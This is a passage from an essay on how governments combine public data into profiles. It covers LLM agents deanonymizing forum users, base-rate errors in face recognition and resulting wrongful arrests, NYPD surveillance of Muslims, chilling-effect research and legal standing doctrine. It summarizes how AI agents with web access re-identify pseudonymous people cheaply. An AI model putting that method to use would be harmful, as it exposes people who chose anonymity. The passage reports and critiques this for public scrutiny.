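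She is most likely to notice the action step, when somebody uses the profile to stop her car or turn her down for a job. The US Border Patrol already runs a programme that covers every step from collection to action. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes how the programme's software scans records from automated licence plate readers, labels some vehicles "suspicious" because of their driving patterns, and flags them for officers to pull over. The plates were all in public view, and taking an unusual route is not an offence. Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop people they do not suspect of any specific crime, as Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media found and Cushing recounted on the blog Techdirt in September 2026.

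Some products may soon combine several steps. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* that Clearview AI, a face-search company that has been sued and fined over its scraping, has a prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates. An officer could then search for a face and receive a profile of the person without ever deciding that one was justified.

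### How three ordinary traits narrow down a city

Linking is easier than it sounds, because traits that are common separately can be rare in combination. Suppose the city has 1,000,000 residents and an officer wants to know who wrote an anonymous post. The post reveals that its author is Muslim, like 1 resident in 50, belongs to a particular union, like 1 in 200, and lives in the postal district around the mosque, like 1 in 60. If the traits are independent, meaning that having one makes a person no more or less likely to have the others, he can multiply:

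1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/60 ≈ 1.7

The first trait leaves 20,000 people, the second leaves 100, and the third leaves about 1.7, which is the average number of people who would have all three traits in a city like this one. The officer already knows that the author has them, so he should expect a list of her and, on average, about 1.7 others, but he can't yet tell which one she is.

Real traits are rarely independent. If a quarter of the city's Muslims live around the mosque, the third trait leaves about 25 of the 100 Muslim union members, and the author is much harder to identify. But if hardly any Muslims lived in that district, one who did would be even easier to identify than the multiplication suggests. Each multiplication should therefore use the trait's frequency among the people still on the list, not its frequency in the whole city.

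Even when the facts are correlated, adding another may still identify the post's author. Suppose the post also mentions a Tuesday appointment at the clinic, which 1 resident in 1,000 has. If that fact is independent of the rest, the expected number of other residents who fit falls from 25 to 0.025, and the author is almost certainly the only person who fits.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender is unique for 87 per cent of Americans. It also cites work by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, who found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. A unique record does not by itself reveal a person's name, but one known address or dated photograph may be enough to link the two.

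### What language models infer and link

Until recently, drawing such clues out of ordinary writing took a skilled person's time. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether language models could do it by giving them the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asking for eight personal attributes, including location, age and income. The first guess of the best model, GPT-4, matched the judgements of careful human readers about 85 per cent of the time, and the researchers estimated that using it cost about a hundredth as much as human labour. They did not score the guesses against the users' own answers, so the figure does not show how often the guesses were true.

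Lermen and colleagues moved from inferring people's attributes to identifying them. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It identified 226 (67 per cent) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

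People who link their accounts are not trying to hide, so a test on people who had been promised some privacy is more troubling. Anthropic, an AI company, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The researchers tested the agent on 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed their past research, and judged that it had identified nine people correctly and two incorrectly. They had no answer key and checked the matches by hand, so this count is less certain than the Hacker News result.

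In a larger experiment, the language models searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. They found 45 per cent of the accounts with a threshold strict enough that 99 per cent of the proposed matches were correct. An older statistical method, which other researchers had used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

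Opinions about films that identify nobody on their own can make their author easier to find when combined. The clearest evidence comes from a harder task, in which the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them again using only those opinions. At a threshold where 90 per cent of proposed matches were correct, the models matched 3 per cent of users who had mentioned just one film in both sets, and 48 per cent of those with ten or more films in common.

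These numbers probably overstate how many people an investigator could find in practice. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their subjects were likely easier to identify than the average user. Most of their tests also included the right answer in the pool, whereas a real investigator may be looking for somebody who has no second account, in which case any name the software offers is wrong. On the other hand, newer models have since overtaken those used in the experiments, such as GPT-5.2.

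### When the match is wrong

Police who scan a crowd for a few wanted people face the same difficulty, because almost everyone they scan is not wanted. Suppose the city's cameras compare 10,000 faces with a list of wanted people in a day, and two of the people who pass are on the list. The software recognises 90 per cent of wanted people and wrongly flags 1 innocent person in 1,000.

- False alerts: 9,998 × 1/1,000 ≈ 10
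- True alerts: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

About 15 per cent of the alerts are correct, so an officer who receives one should expect it to be wrong, even though the vendor can truthfully advertise that its software clears 99.9 per cent of innocent people. Software that made a tenth as many false matches would produce about one false alert a day and raise the share of correct alerts to 64 per cent. But on a day when no wanted person passes, every alert is false however good the software is. The harm depends on what officers do next. Ten people lose a few minutes if officers compare the faces themselves and wave them through, but officers who treat an alert as an identification may arrest ten innocent people a day.

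Detectives more often work in the other direction, searching an archive for faces similar to one picture of a suspect. If the software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten lookalikes, whether or not the archive includes the offender. Scraping enlarges these archives and adds many people who have never been arrested. Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, opens a discussion of mistaken identifications with the case of Harvey Eugene Murphy Jr. A company had scraped his images from online databases, and its software matched them to an armed robber.

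A similar mistake put Alain Vizcay Osorio in jail. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. According to Osorio's lawsuit, Detective Ryan Kilmer relied solely on a face recognition match to identify him as the suspect. Uniting Now's *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (2026) reports that police arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025 and held him until he posted bond on 24 January, and that prosecutors dropped the charges on 7 May. He had shown that he was not at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024, apparently through confusion with the date of the attempted fraud.

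In early November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reported. He also declined, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Because a judge assumes at this point that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, the ruling lets Osorio try to prove his case but doesn't establish that he has. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

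The complaint says that Kilmer's own department treated a face match only as a lead, which is a common rule. A model policy for Kentucky police from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) warns that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause to arrest". Such a rule does little good if a detective can leave the software out of his warrant application. Meredith found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Lawyers in two other cases make similar accusations. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief supporting a defendant, argues that a detective told a judge of an "identification" when the software had returned "multiple photos of multiple people". ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) alleges that police used a false match to get a warrant for Robert Dillon,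 a commercial crabber, and concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime.

If Meredith is right about the law, Osorio's arrest was illegal, and a defender of the sufficiency thesis can condemn it. Porcha Woodruff's case is harder for the thesis. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested her over a carjacking after a mistaken face match, when she was eight months pregnant, and kept her in jail for 10 hours. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant, because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. American law allows police to arrest an innocent person if they had good enough grounds at the time. Without that rule they could hardly arrest anyone, but it means that an agency can obey the law while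 its software regularly leads officers to the wrong person.

### Could a patient person always have done it?

A defender of the city's tool can reply that these complaints are about bad software and careless detectives, and that combining public facts correctly wrongs nobody. Biographers and private investigators have always combined public facts this way. An officer may read the resident's notice, look at the rally photograph and remember both, and it is hard to say when he wrongs her. The defender concludes that if each act is permissible, so is the whole series.

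That last step is doubtful even without computers. A man who spent a month following the resident and noting where she slept and prayed would alarm most people, and stalking laws can punish a course of conduct even if each act would be lawful on its own. But those laws usually apply only if he meant to frighten her or should have known that he would. A secret file does not frighten someone who has never heard of it, so critics of the tool need to explain what else is wrong with compiling one.

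In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a freedom of information case, the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record even though many of the entries were public somewhere. The justices recognised a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of facts that someone could find only by searching courthouses around the country. Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous users can no longer rely on this kind of obscurity, because language models have removed most of the expense of identifying them. At the prices they report, an agency could try to unmask 1,000 anonymous accounts for between $1,000 and $4,000. A human investigator spending half a day on each account would need about two years.

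The cost of a car and a team of officers used to keep police from following people out of curiosity, but a profile now costs about as much as a cup of coffee. Low cost alone does not make an act wrong. Search engines made research cheap, and few people want to go back.

The reply based on scale is stronger, because the patient person could not have done some of these searches. He could pick a suspect and follow her, but to find out who had been to a mosque, a rally and a clinic last month, he would have had to watch everyone in the city before he knew what he was looking for. The city's tool can find the people who went to all three in seconds. It can therefore make suspects of people nobody had suspected, and everyone in the data is exposed to the search, including people no officer would have bothered to follow.

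American judges are now considering this argument in cases about licence plate readers. On the patient-person view, a nationwide network of cameras does nothing new, because any officer may note down a passing plate. *Federal Judge Rules a Flock Search Was ‘Indiscriminate Mass Surveillance’ and Unconstitutional* (Koebler, 2026) describes a federal ruling that rejected this view. The judge held that an officer should have obtained a warrant before searching the network run by the company Flock, which was quickly "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice". In the Oklahoma case covered by *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (Police1, 2026), the deputy began following a rental car only because it had California plates. But the law is not settled. In *United States of America v. Lawrence Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the U.S. District Court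 for the Northern District of Ohio, the judge called a warrantless search of plate-reader databases a "close and difficult constitutional question".

The profile contains facts that were never public, even though the tool built it from public ones. The resident published a notice about a food drive, but neither she nor anyone else published that she was being treated for addiction. A neighbour might have worked this out by watching the clinic door, but that would not have made her treatment public, and if he had told her employer, most people would say he had wronged her. Californian law already separates an inference from its sources to some extent. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers may ask to see the inferences a business has drawn about them, even when it drew them from public information that the privacy statute exempts.

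Under this reply, some surprising inferences are still acceptable. A journalist who compares a mayor's property records with the city's contracts may also reveal something nobody had published, such as a bribe. The mayor cannot reasonably complain, because how he uses his office is the public's business. The resident's medical treatment is not the public's business, and being able to deduce it from lawful purchases gives an agency no better claim to know it.

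## What surveilled communities experience

The resident in the example doesn't know that her city keeps a file on her. Muslims in and around New York were in much the same position until August 2011, when the Associated Press began publishing leaked documents in which the New York City Police Department (NYPD) described their mosques, cafés and student clubs. The leaked files, interviews, sworn police testimony and a federal lawsuit provide an unusually full record of what it is like for a community to find out.

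### Police mapping of Muslim life in New York

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NYPD's Intelligence Division set up a Demographics Unit to record where Muslims lived, shopped and prayed. It worked from a list of 28 "ancestries of interest" that covered almost every Muslim-majority country. Plainclothes officers known as "rakers" sat in cafés and listened to the customers, while "mosque crawlers" reported on sermons.

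Any passer-by could have seen much of what went into the files. According to the plaintiffs in *Hassan v. City of New York* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, 2015), officers noted a flyer for Quran lessons, a shop sign about closing for Friday prayer, and customers who went to a Dunkin' Donuts after the service. Other details came from deception, as when one officer joined a Muslim student group's rafting trip and recorded how often the students prayed.

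Some of the NYPD's surveillance of Muslims took place in New Jersey. The state's attorney general, Jeffrey Chiesa, concluded in 2012, after a three-month review, that the NYPD had broken no state law. This left New Jersey's Muslims with no state remedy, as the Associated Press' *NJ official* reported. "Based on what we saw, their conduct was permissible," an official involved in the review told Religion News Service. The review did not settle whether singling out Muslims violated the federal Constitution. In *Hassan*, the appeals court ruled that the plaintiffs had plausibly claimed that it did, and the city settled in 2018. The programme is therefore a doubtful example of surveillance that was lawful but wrong, though for years the people it watched had no court ruling in their favour.

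The fullest account of its effects is *Mapping Muslims*, published in 2013 by a Muslim civil liberties coalition (MACLC), a law school clinic (CLEAR) and an Asian American legal defence fund (AALDEF). Two of the groups interviewed 57 American Muslims, found largely through their own networks, including imams, students, shopkeepers and former employees of the Intelligence Division. Most interviewees, including some civil rights lawyers, would speak only anonymously. Every interviewee described some harm.

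Many had changed how they worshipped. A Brooklyn imam reported that people were praying at home because of a police camera outside his mosque. Ahsan Samad, a 26-year-old from Brooklyn, stopped going to his mosque after two detectives came to his door and questioned him about his online activities. Another young man discovered that a friend from prayers was an undercover officer. He stayed away for a year, and now he leaves after praying without befriending anyone. Imams found private counselling difficult because they could not tell a troubled worshipper's question from an informant's attempt to draw them out.

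Worshippers also became suspicious of one another. Interviewees admitted avoiding newcomers, converts and anyone who seemed too interested in politics. Student groups screened speakers by guessing whom the police might consider extreme. Some people hesitated to report a stolen phone or a hate crime to the local precinct because they no longer believed that ordinary policing was separate from intelligence work. These harms affect the community as well as individuals. If a congregation stops organising trips and Sunday classes, its members lose those activities even if the police have no file on any of them.

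The groups that ran the interviews opposed the programme, and people with experiences to report were probably more willing to talk to them. A representative survey found less worry. In 2017, the Pew Research Center's *The Muslim American experience in the Trump era* found that 35 per cent of American Muslims were very or somewhat worried that the government was monitoring their calls and emails because of their religion, while 53 per cent were not worried at all. Fewer Muslims (59 per cent) than members of the general public (70 per cent) thought that the government was probably monitoring them.

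The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Pew asked Muslims across the country about phones and email, three years after the NYPD had disbanded the unit. It did not ask New Yorkers about unmarked cars outside their mosques. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of harm that occurred, but not of how common those harms were.

The plaintiffs in *Hassan* described more tangible losses. Syed Farhaj Hassan, a US Army soldier who had worked in military intelligence, cut back his mosque attendance because he feared for his security clearance. Two businesses claimed the surveillance had scared off customers, and two homeowners said a photograph of their house, published online in connection with the programme, had lowered its value. The case settled, so no trial tested these claims. New York argued that the Associated Press had caused any injury by revealing the programme.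 The judges disagreed, reasoning that unequal treatment was itself an injury. New York also overlooked how poorly the police had kept the secret, since some worshippers had noticed the parked cars and cameras themselves.

Thomas Galati, the head of the Intelligence Division, testified in June 2012 that the Demographics Unit's reports had never given him a lead in his six years there. He still considered the unit an important tool. *NYPD*, an Associated Press news report on his testimony, explains that if police received a tip about an Afghan terrorist in the city, they would know where he was likely to rent a room or buy groceries. Such information could be worth having even if police had not yet needed it. But Galati's example of useful intelligence was a conversation in which two Pakistani men complained about airport security. He justified keeping a record of it because the men spoke Urdu,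 a language with tens of millions of speakers, and a terrorist might therefore feel comfortable in the café where they were talking.

The unit's former senior analyst, Mitchell Silber, said it had supplied the tip that led to a conviction for plotting to bomb a subway station, but Galati could find no evidence of this. The FBI in New Jersey said the NYPD's operations there had damaged the bureau's relations with Muslims and put national security at risk.

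New York has since added some outside oversight of political investigations. A civilian representative must report each year on whether the police have substantially followed their court-approved guidelines (Handschu Committee, 2026).

### A prayer app in the location market

The app Muslim Pro shows users when to pray and which direction to face. In November 2020 Joseph Cox, then at the technology site Motherboard, reported that the app was sending users' locations to a data broker called X-Mode, which sold location data to contractors and through them to the US military. The app had more than 98 million downloads. Muslim Pro denied selling data to the military, and within days said it was ending its relationship with X-Mode.

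Users complained that the app had betrayed them. It helped them practise their religion, but it also put their data on a market whose buyers included a military fighting in several Muslim countries. Nobody has publicly shown that the military used the data against any particular person.

Their religious practice also gave them a particular reason to share the data, because a prayer app uses a person's location to calculate prayer times and the direction of Mecca. The law is still unsettled on whether the government may buy such records without a warrant, but in January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, announced an order barring X-Mode and its successor from selling sensitive location data. The agency had alleged, among other things, that X-Mode did not fully tell people that their data would go to government contractors for national security purposes.

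### Immigrants and students whose posts led to arrest

Public posts have led to jail for some noncitizens in the United States. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began investigating people who had protested on campuses about the war in Gaza. A team of analysts received about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 per cent of the people named and sent the reports to senior officials.

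Agents then arrested several students and graduates, including Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had recently studied at Columbia University. The grounds officials gave included attending protests, associating with pro-Palestinian groups, posting on social media and writing opinion pieces. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026) that none of the reports relied on violence or material support for terrorism. Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an article in the student newspaper, spent more than six weeks in detention.

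This evidence is stronger than the New York interviews because the findings come from a nine-day trial in Massachusetts, and the government did not dispute them in the California case. The Massachusetts judge found that officials had set out to chill the speech of noncitizen academics. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which brought that case, later won further protection for noncitizens. According to AAUP's *Landmark ruling blocks ideological deportation policy targeting pro-Palestine scholars*, the government can now defend a change in someone's immigration status only by proving one of a few things, such as a criminal conviction after 30 September 2025. In August 2026, the California judge held that the immigration provisions behind the arrests were unconstitutional when officials used them to punish protected speech.

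A defender of the sufficiency thesis can therefore condemn the arrests, but can less easily condemn the monitoring that preceded them, because the analysts needed no warrant to read public posts. Noncitizens could not know in advance which posts would matter, because officials never clearly defined the antisemitism they said they were looking for. By the time judges ruled, Khalil had spent more than three months in detention.

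Many people had reason to fear jail, though only a few were jailed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the professors, reports that noncitizen students and academics withdrew from conferences and stayed away from protests. The unions UAW, CWA and AFT allege in their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) that members also pulled back, deleting accounts, giving up leadership roles and even avoiding voting in union elections. Some American citizens also went quiet because they feared drawing attention to noncitizen relatives or colleagues.

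The complaint cites procurement records to show that the government can read large numbers of social media posts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a five-year licence for software from Zignal Labs, which advertises that it analyses more than 8 billion posts a day. ICE also bought Tangles, which can try to identify faces, assess the sentiment of someone's posts and put accounts on a watch list. In October 2025 ICE asked companies how they would staff two teams to search social media and other sources and compile dossiers. The purchases are documented, but a court has yet to decide the unions' allegation that agencies use such tools to look for disfavoured opinions.

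EFF, a digital rights group that represents the unions, also cites the unions' survey of their members. It reports that more than 60 per cent of United Auto Workers (UAW) respondents who knew of the monitoring had changed what they did on social media, as had over 30 per cent of those in the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Among noncitizen respondents who knew of it, the figures were over 80 per cent in the UAW and over 40 per cent in the CWA.

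Those numbers may not represent union members as a whole. In July 2025 UAW 2478, the union local at the California Institute of Technology, urged members to complete an anonymous survey on the monitoring because it would "help mount a comprehensive legal defensive". This may have been the survey in the complaint. Either way, such an appeal attracts people who already care about the issue. Suppose a union invites 1,000 members, 100 reply, and 90 of those know about the programme. If 60 per cent of the 90 have changed their behaviour, that is 54 people. They might be almost the only ones in the union, or the true number might be far higher, since a frightened noncitizen has good reason to ignore a questionnaire about government surveillance. The gap between citizens and noncitizens is more informative than either total, because both groups answered the same appeal.

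### Dating profiles in a training set

People who post openly can also expose others who have posted nothing. In a 2018 study, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University took 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people from public profiles on an American dating website. They inferred each person's sexual orientation from the sex of the partners that person was seeking, then trained software to predict it from the face. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the software picked the gay man 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for human judges.

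That test is much easier than finding gay men in a crowd, where most matches would be false, as with police face scans. Other researchers argued that the software was picking up glasses, facial hair and camera angles rather than fixed facial features. Wang and Kosinski said they published the work to warn that companies and governments could build the same thing. Two large American gay rights organisations called the work dangerous junk science.

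There is little evidence of how the daters felt about the research, because nobody seems to have asked them. Many would presumably have objected, since they had made their orientation public to meet partners, and the researchers used it to build a tool that might expose a man who had told no one. Even an inaccurate tool could be dangerous in a country that punishes homosexuality, because the police there may not care much how often it is wrong.

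In July 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic newsletter, used commercially available records to link a phone running the gay dating app Grindr to Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill, a senior official of the US bishops' conference. He resigned shortly before the story appeared.

### How researchers measure chilling effects

It is hard to count the things people decide not to do. Researchers have mainly tried looking for changes in behaviour after a surveillance programme becomes public, running experiments, and asking people directly.

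Jonathon Penney took the first approach in a 2016 study of Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, using keywords that the Department of Homeland Security had said it monitored. He collected their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, a period that included Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Penney fitted a trend to the months before June and compared it with what happened afterwards. Views immediately dropped by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

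This is real behaviour, recorded without anyone knowing that a researcher would look at it. The weak point is the earlier trend. Terrorism articles attract readers when terrorism is in the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing took place only two months before the disclosures, so some of the decline may have been readers losing interest. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar but smaller effect in Google searches, which makes that explanation less likely. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by a few per cent.

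Other evidence from the same months suggests that the disclosures did not change how most people used the internet. Sören Preibusch examined web searches and browsing records and reported in 2015 that interest in privacy rose briefly after the disclosures and then faded, with no lasting move to privacy tools. This is compatible with Penney's result, since someone can skip an article about al-Qaeda without learning to use encryption.

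A study of East Germany is closer to what the New York mosques went through because it measured the effects of informers. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared counties on either side of district borders, where the Stasi, the East German secret police, had recruited informers at different rates. Years after reunification, people in the counties with more informers trusted others less and earned less. The Stasi could destroy a career or imprison a critic, so the size of these effects would not carry over to an American city. But the loss of trust closely resembles what the New York interviewees described.

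Experiments are better at isolating a cause because researchers randomly choose who is told about the surveillance. In a 2016 study, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed some of her 255 participants a reminder that the government monitors online activity. All of them then saw an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. The reminder's effect depended on whether participants thought most Americans agreed with them and whether they considered the surveillance justified. Among those who considered it justified, the reminder made people who thought they were in the minority less willing to speak. Stoycheff measured what people said they would do about one post a few minutes after reading a reminder, whereas real surveillance lasts much longer.

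People may also react to being watched without realising it. In a 2024 experiment by Kiley Seymour and colleagues in Sydney, participants who knew cameras were filming them became aware of faces almost a second faster than a control group, though they reported little concern about the cameras. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which people say surveillance does not bother them, although it does not show that surveillance makes people give up political opinions.

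Surveys can also overstate how much surveillance changes behavior. In another study by Penney, about six in ten American internet users said, in answer to a hypothetical question, that government surveillance would make them less likely to write about certain topics online. When Dawinder Sidhu asked American Muslims in 2007 whether they had actually changed their internet use because the government might be monitoring it, fewer than one in ten said they had.

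Together, the studies suggest that surveillance deters a minority of people from a limited range of activities, at least when they are only vaguely aware that somebody may be watching. The effect appears much stronger when people know that the watchers are interested in them and can do them serious harm, as noncitizen students did in 2025. We can learn little about such a group from an average for the whole population. If the 2 per cent of a city's residents who stop attending meetings all belong to the same mosque, the mosque may have to close its Sunday school, even though attendance across the city may hardly change.

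### Why some people cannot stay out of sight

Avoiding surveillance costs money. A person with a house, a car and a private doctor can do most things in private, while somebody who sleeps on the street has to do them in public, on camera. American law protects what people do in public much less than what they do at home. Amnesty International found in 2022 that in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, neighbourhoods with a higher share of non-white residents had more cameras that the police could use for face recognition.

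Poor people also have to hand over more information to get help. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families after somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect. It draws on the county's records of public services, including treatment for addiction and mental illness. These records are a lawful source and may be quite accurate, but they leave out families who pay for a private clinic. Two mothers with the same addiction can get different scores because one had better insurance.

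Privacy settings on open platforms also protect some people better than others. A private account works well for somebody who only wants to share holiday pictures, but it is useless to a union organiser, a sex worker looking for clients or a volunteer advertising a food drive, because they need strangers to find them. According to the unions' complaint, the immigration service also requires noncitizens applying for certain benefits to disclose their social media accounts.

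Poor and marginal people do not always gain from having less data about them. Michele Gilman and Rebecca Green argued in *The Surveillance Gap* (2018) that too much privacy can be as damaging as too little. They looked at undocumented immigrants, day labourers, homeless people and people with criminal convictions, many of whom are missing from the records that institutions rely on. A labourer who works for cash may be unable to prove that an employer cheated him. Someone without an address or identity papers may miss out on benefits she is legally entitled to. Officials deciding where to put a clinic can also easily overlook people who do not appear in the statistics.

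The same person can have both problems, with a thick police file and no medical records. Surveillance can even be the reason the medical records are missing. If an immigrant stays away from a hospital because she thinks it shares data with ICE, the hospital has no record of her illness, and the health department undercounts cases. Gilman and Green's argument is a good objection to minimizing data collection in every setting. It does less to justify the city's tool, because the groups they describe need records that help them claim wages, benefits and care, and a searchable history of where they prayed doesn't help them do so.

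### Residents who want more surveillance

Many people in heavily policed areas want more protection, and some want more cameras. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 2020, soon after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, 61 per cent of Black Americans wanted the police to spend as much time in their area as they already did, and another 20 per cent wanted them to spend more. Gallup asked about officers, not surveillance, but the results are a reason to be careful about generalizing about what these communities think. When Chicago's mayor decided to drop ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire, aldermen from some of the city's most violent wards voted to keep it.

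Some evidence supports the use of public cameras. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of research and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The clearest benefits were in car parks. There was no significant effect on violent crime, which is usually what frightened residents care about most. Cameras can also help police investigate crimes. Matthew Ashby studied about 250,000 offences on Britain's railways between 2011 and 2015. Investigators had footage in 45 per cent of cases and found it useful in 29 per cent of all cases. These figures would be lower on most streets, because railways have unusually many cameras, but footage could still determine whether police find a robber.

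People who live with shootings know things about their streets that campaigners from elsewhere do not, so their requests for surveillance deserve as much credence as their accounts of its harms. Some of this support may still come from ignorance or desperation, as critics sometimes argue, since few residents know how long the police keep footage or what software they run on it.

Most of the support is for measures such as a camera on a particular corner or a quicker response to gunfire. The New York interviews and the unions' complaint are instead about officials looking for people who hold a particular religion or opinion. A shopkeeper near the mosque who has been robbed twice could, without contradiction, ask the city for a camera outside his door and object to a tool that lists everyone who came to Friday prayers.

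## Which harms courts recognise, and the Clearview cases

A resident can object to the city's surveillance tool at a council meeting, but to sue over it she usually has to persuade a judge that it has injured her. Much of what watched communities lose is hard to describe as an injury. A congregation whose members have stopped making friends at prayers, for example, has no obvious claim against anyone. A surveillance system can therefore run for years without any court deciding whether it is lawful.

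### Standing and the letter in the drawer

To sue in a US federal court, a person must have standing, which means showing that the defendant has caused them a concrete injury, or is about to, and that a court could remedy it. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people who had learned that the US Army kept files on lawful political activity argued that this chilled their speech. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they could not sue, because they objected only to the existence of the files and could not identify anything specific that the Army had done or threatened to do to them.

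*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned the collection of foreigners' messages under Section 702. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers whose overseas contacts were likely targets had begun flying abroad to speak to them in person. Five justices held that the plaintiffs had no standing. They could not show that interception was "certainly impending", and their travel costs did not count because they had chosen to incur them. The list of targets was secret, so they could hardly have proved more. The government had assured the Court that it would tell criminal defendants when it used such evidence, so that they could challenge the law, but prosecutors had not been doing this.

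The Court explained what it means by a concrete injury in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). A car dealer had refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report listed his name as a possible match for one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with the same kind of alert on file. The Court let 1,853 of them seek damages over the alert because TransUnion had sent their reports to a business. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer, and the Court held that those people had no standing to make that claim.

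The resident's file looks a lot like that letter until somebody opens it. If an officer reads about her clinic visits, she has a better argument, because American courts have long treated prying into private affairs as an injury, but she can only make that argument if she finds out that he looked.

The standing rule has a serious purpose. Kavanaugh argued that elected officials, who answer to voters, should decide how vigorously to enforce the law, and would lose this power if anyone could sue over any violation. Judges also tend to decide better when a case involves a real injury. But a court that dismisses a case for lack of standing has not found the surveillance lawful, so a defender of the sufficiency thesis cannot count the dismissal as proof of compliance.

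### Losses too small or too widely shared

A court that does hear a claim usually asks whether the harm passes a threshold, and awards nothing if it doesn't. Some American privacy scholars argue that this all-or-nothing test gradually erodes privacy. They call a small intrusion with little immediate risk a "privacy nick". A doorbell camera can be one, and so can a summer camp's use of face recognition to send parents pictures of their children. Hardly anyone would sue over either. But people get used to each device, and because American privacy law depends partly on what people reasonably expect, the next device is easier to justify. A city that already owns street cameras can add face recognition cheaply, although its residents might have rejected both if the city had proposed them together.

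Judges do not always go along with this. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court protected location records even though most people were long used to phones collecting them. Courts also have good reason to ignore trivial harms, because otherwise people could sue over every doorbell camera. The scholars' stronger argument is that lawsuits over individual harm are a poor way to control thousands of small intrusions, and that legislators may have to restrict the tools themselves.

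By October 2026, the UK Supreme Court had not yet ruled on whether data protection claims must meet a seriousness threshold. *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) concerns a pension administrator that posted the benefit statements of 432 current and former Sussex police officers to out-of-date addresses. The statements included their salaries, birth dates and national insurance numbers. The company urged the justices to rule that trivial breaches deserve no compensation, according to Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages*. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a seriousness threshold in 2023, although a claimant there must still prove some actual damage.

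Other harms are hard to litigate because they fall on people whose data nobody collected. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the American legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that privacy law focuses on the relationship between a company and the person who supplies the data. She argues that it neglects that person's relationship to others who resemble her, although companies value data largely for what it reveals about such groups. In one of her examples, photographs that people share with an app could help police train software to recognise gang tattoos, and officers might then detain a stranger because of a design on his arm. The people who uploaded the photographs may have consented to every use of them and been unharmed. The detained man never used the app, so he has no consent to withdraw and no photograph to delete.

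Viljoen concludes that giving individuals more control over their own data would not help him, and that democratic institutions should decide which data is collected and for whose benefit. Her diagnosis seems right for the city's tool, which can learn about a whole congregation from the members who post. But American courts do sometimes recognise harm to a group. The New Jersey Muslims in *Hassan* got past the standing rule because the judges accepted unequal treatment as an injury in itself. Plaintiffs generally have to show, though, that officials meant to single out the group, so they may not have a claim if software merely happens to flag its members more often.

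### Compliance on paper

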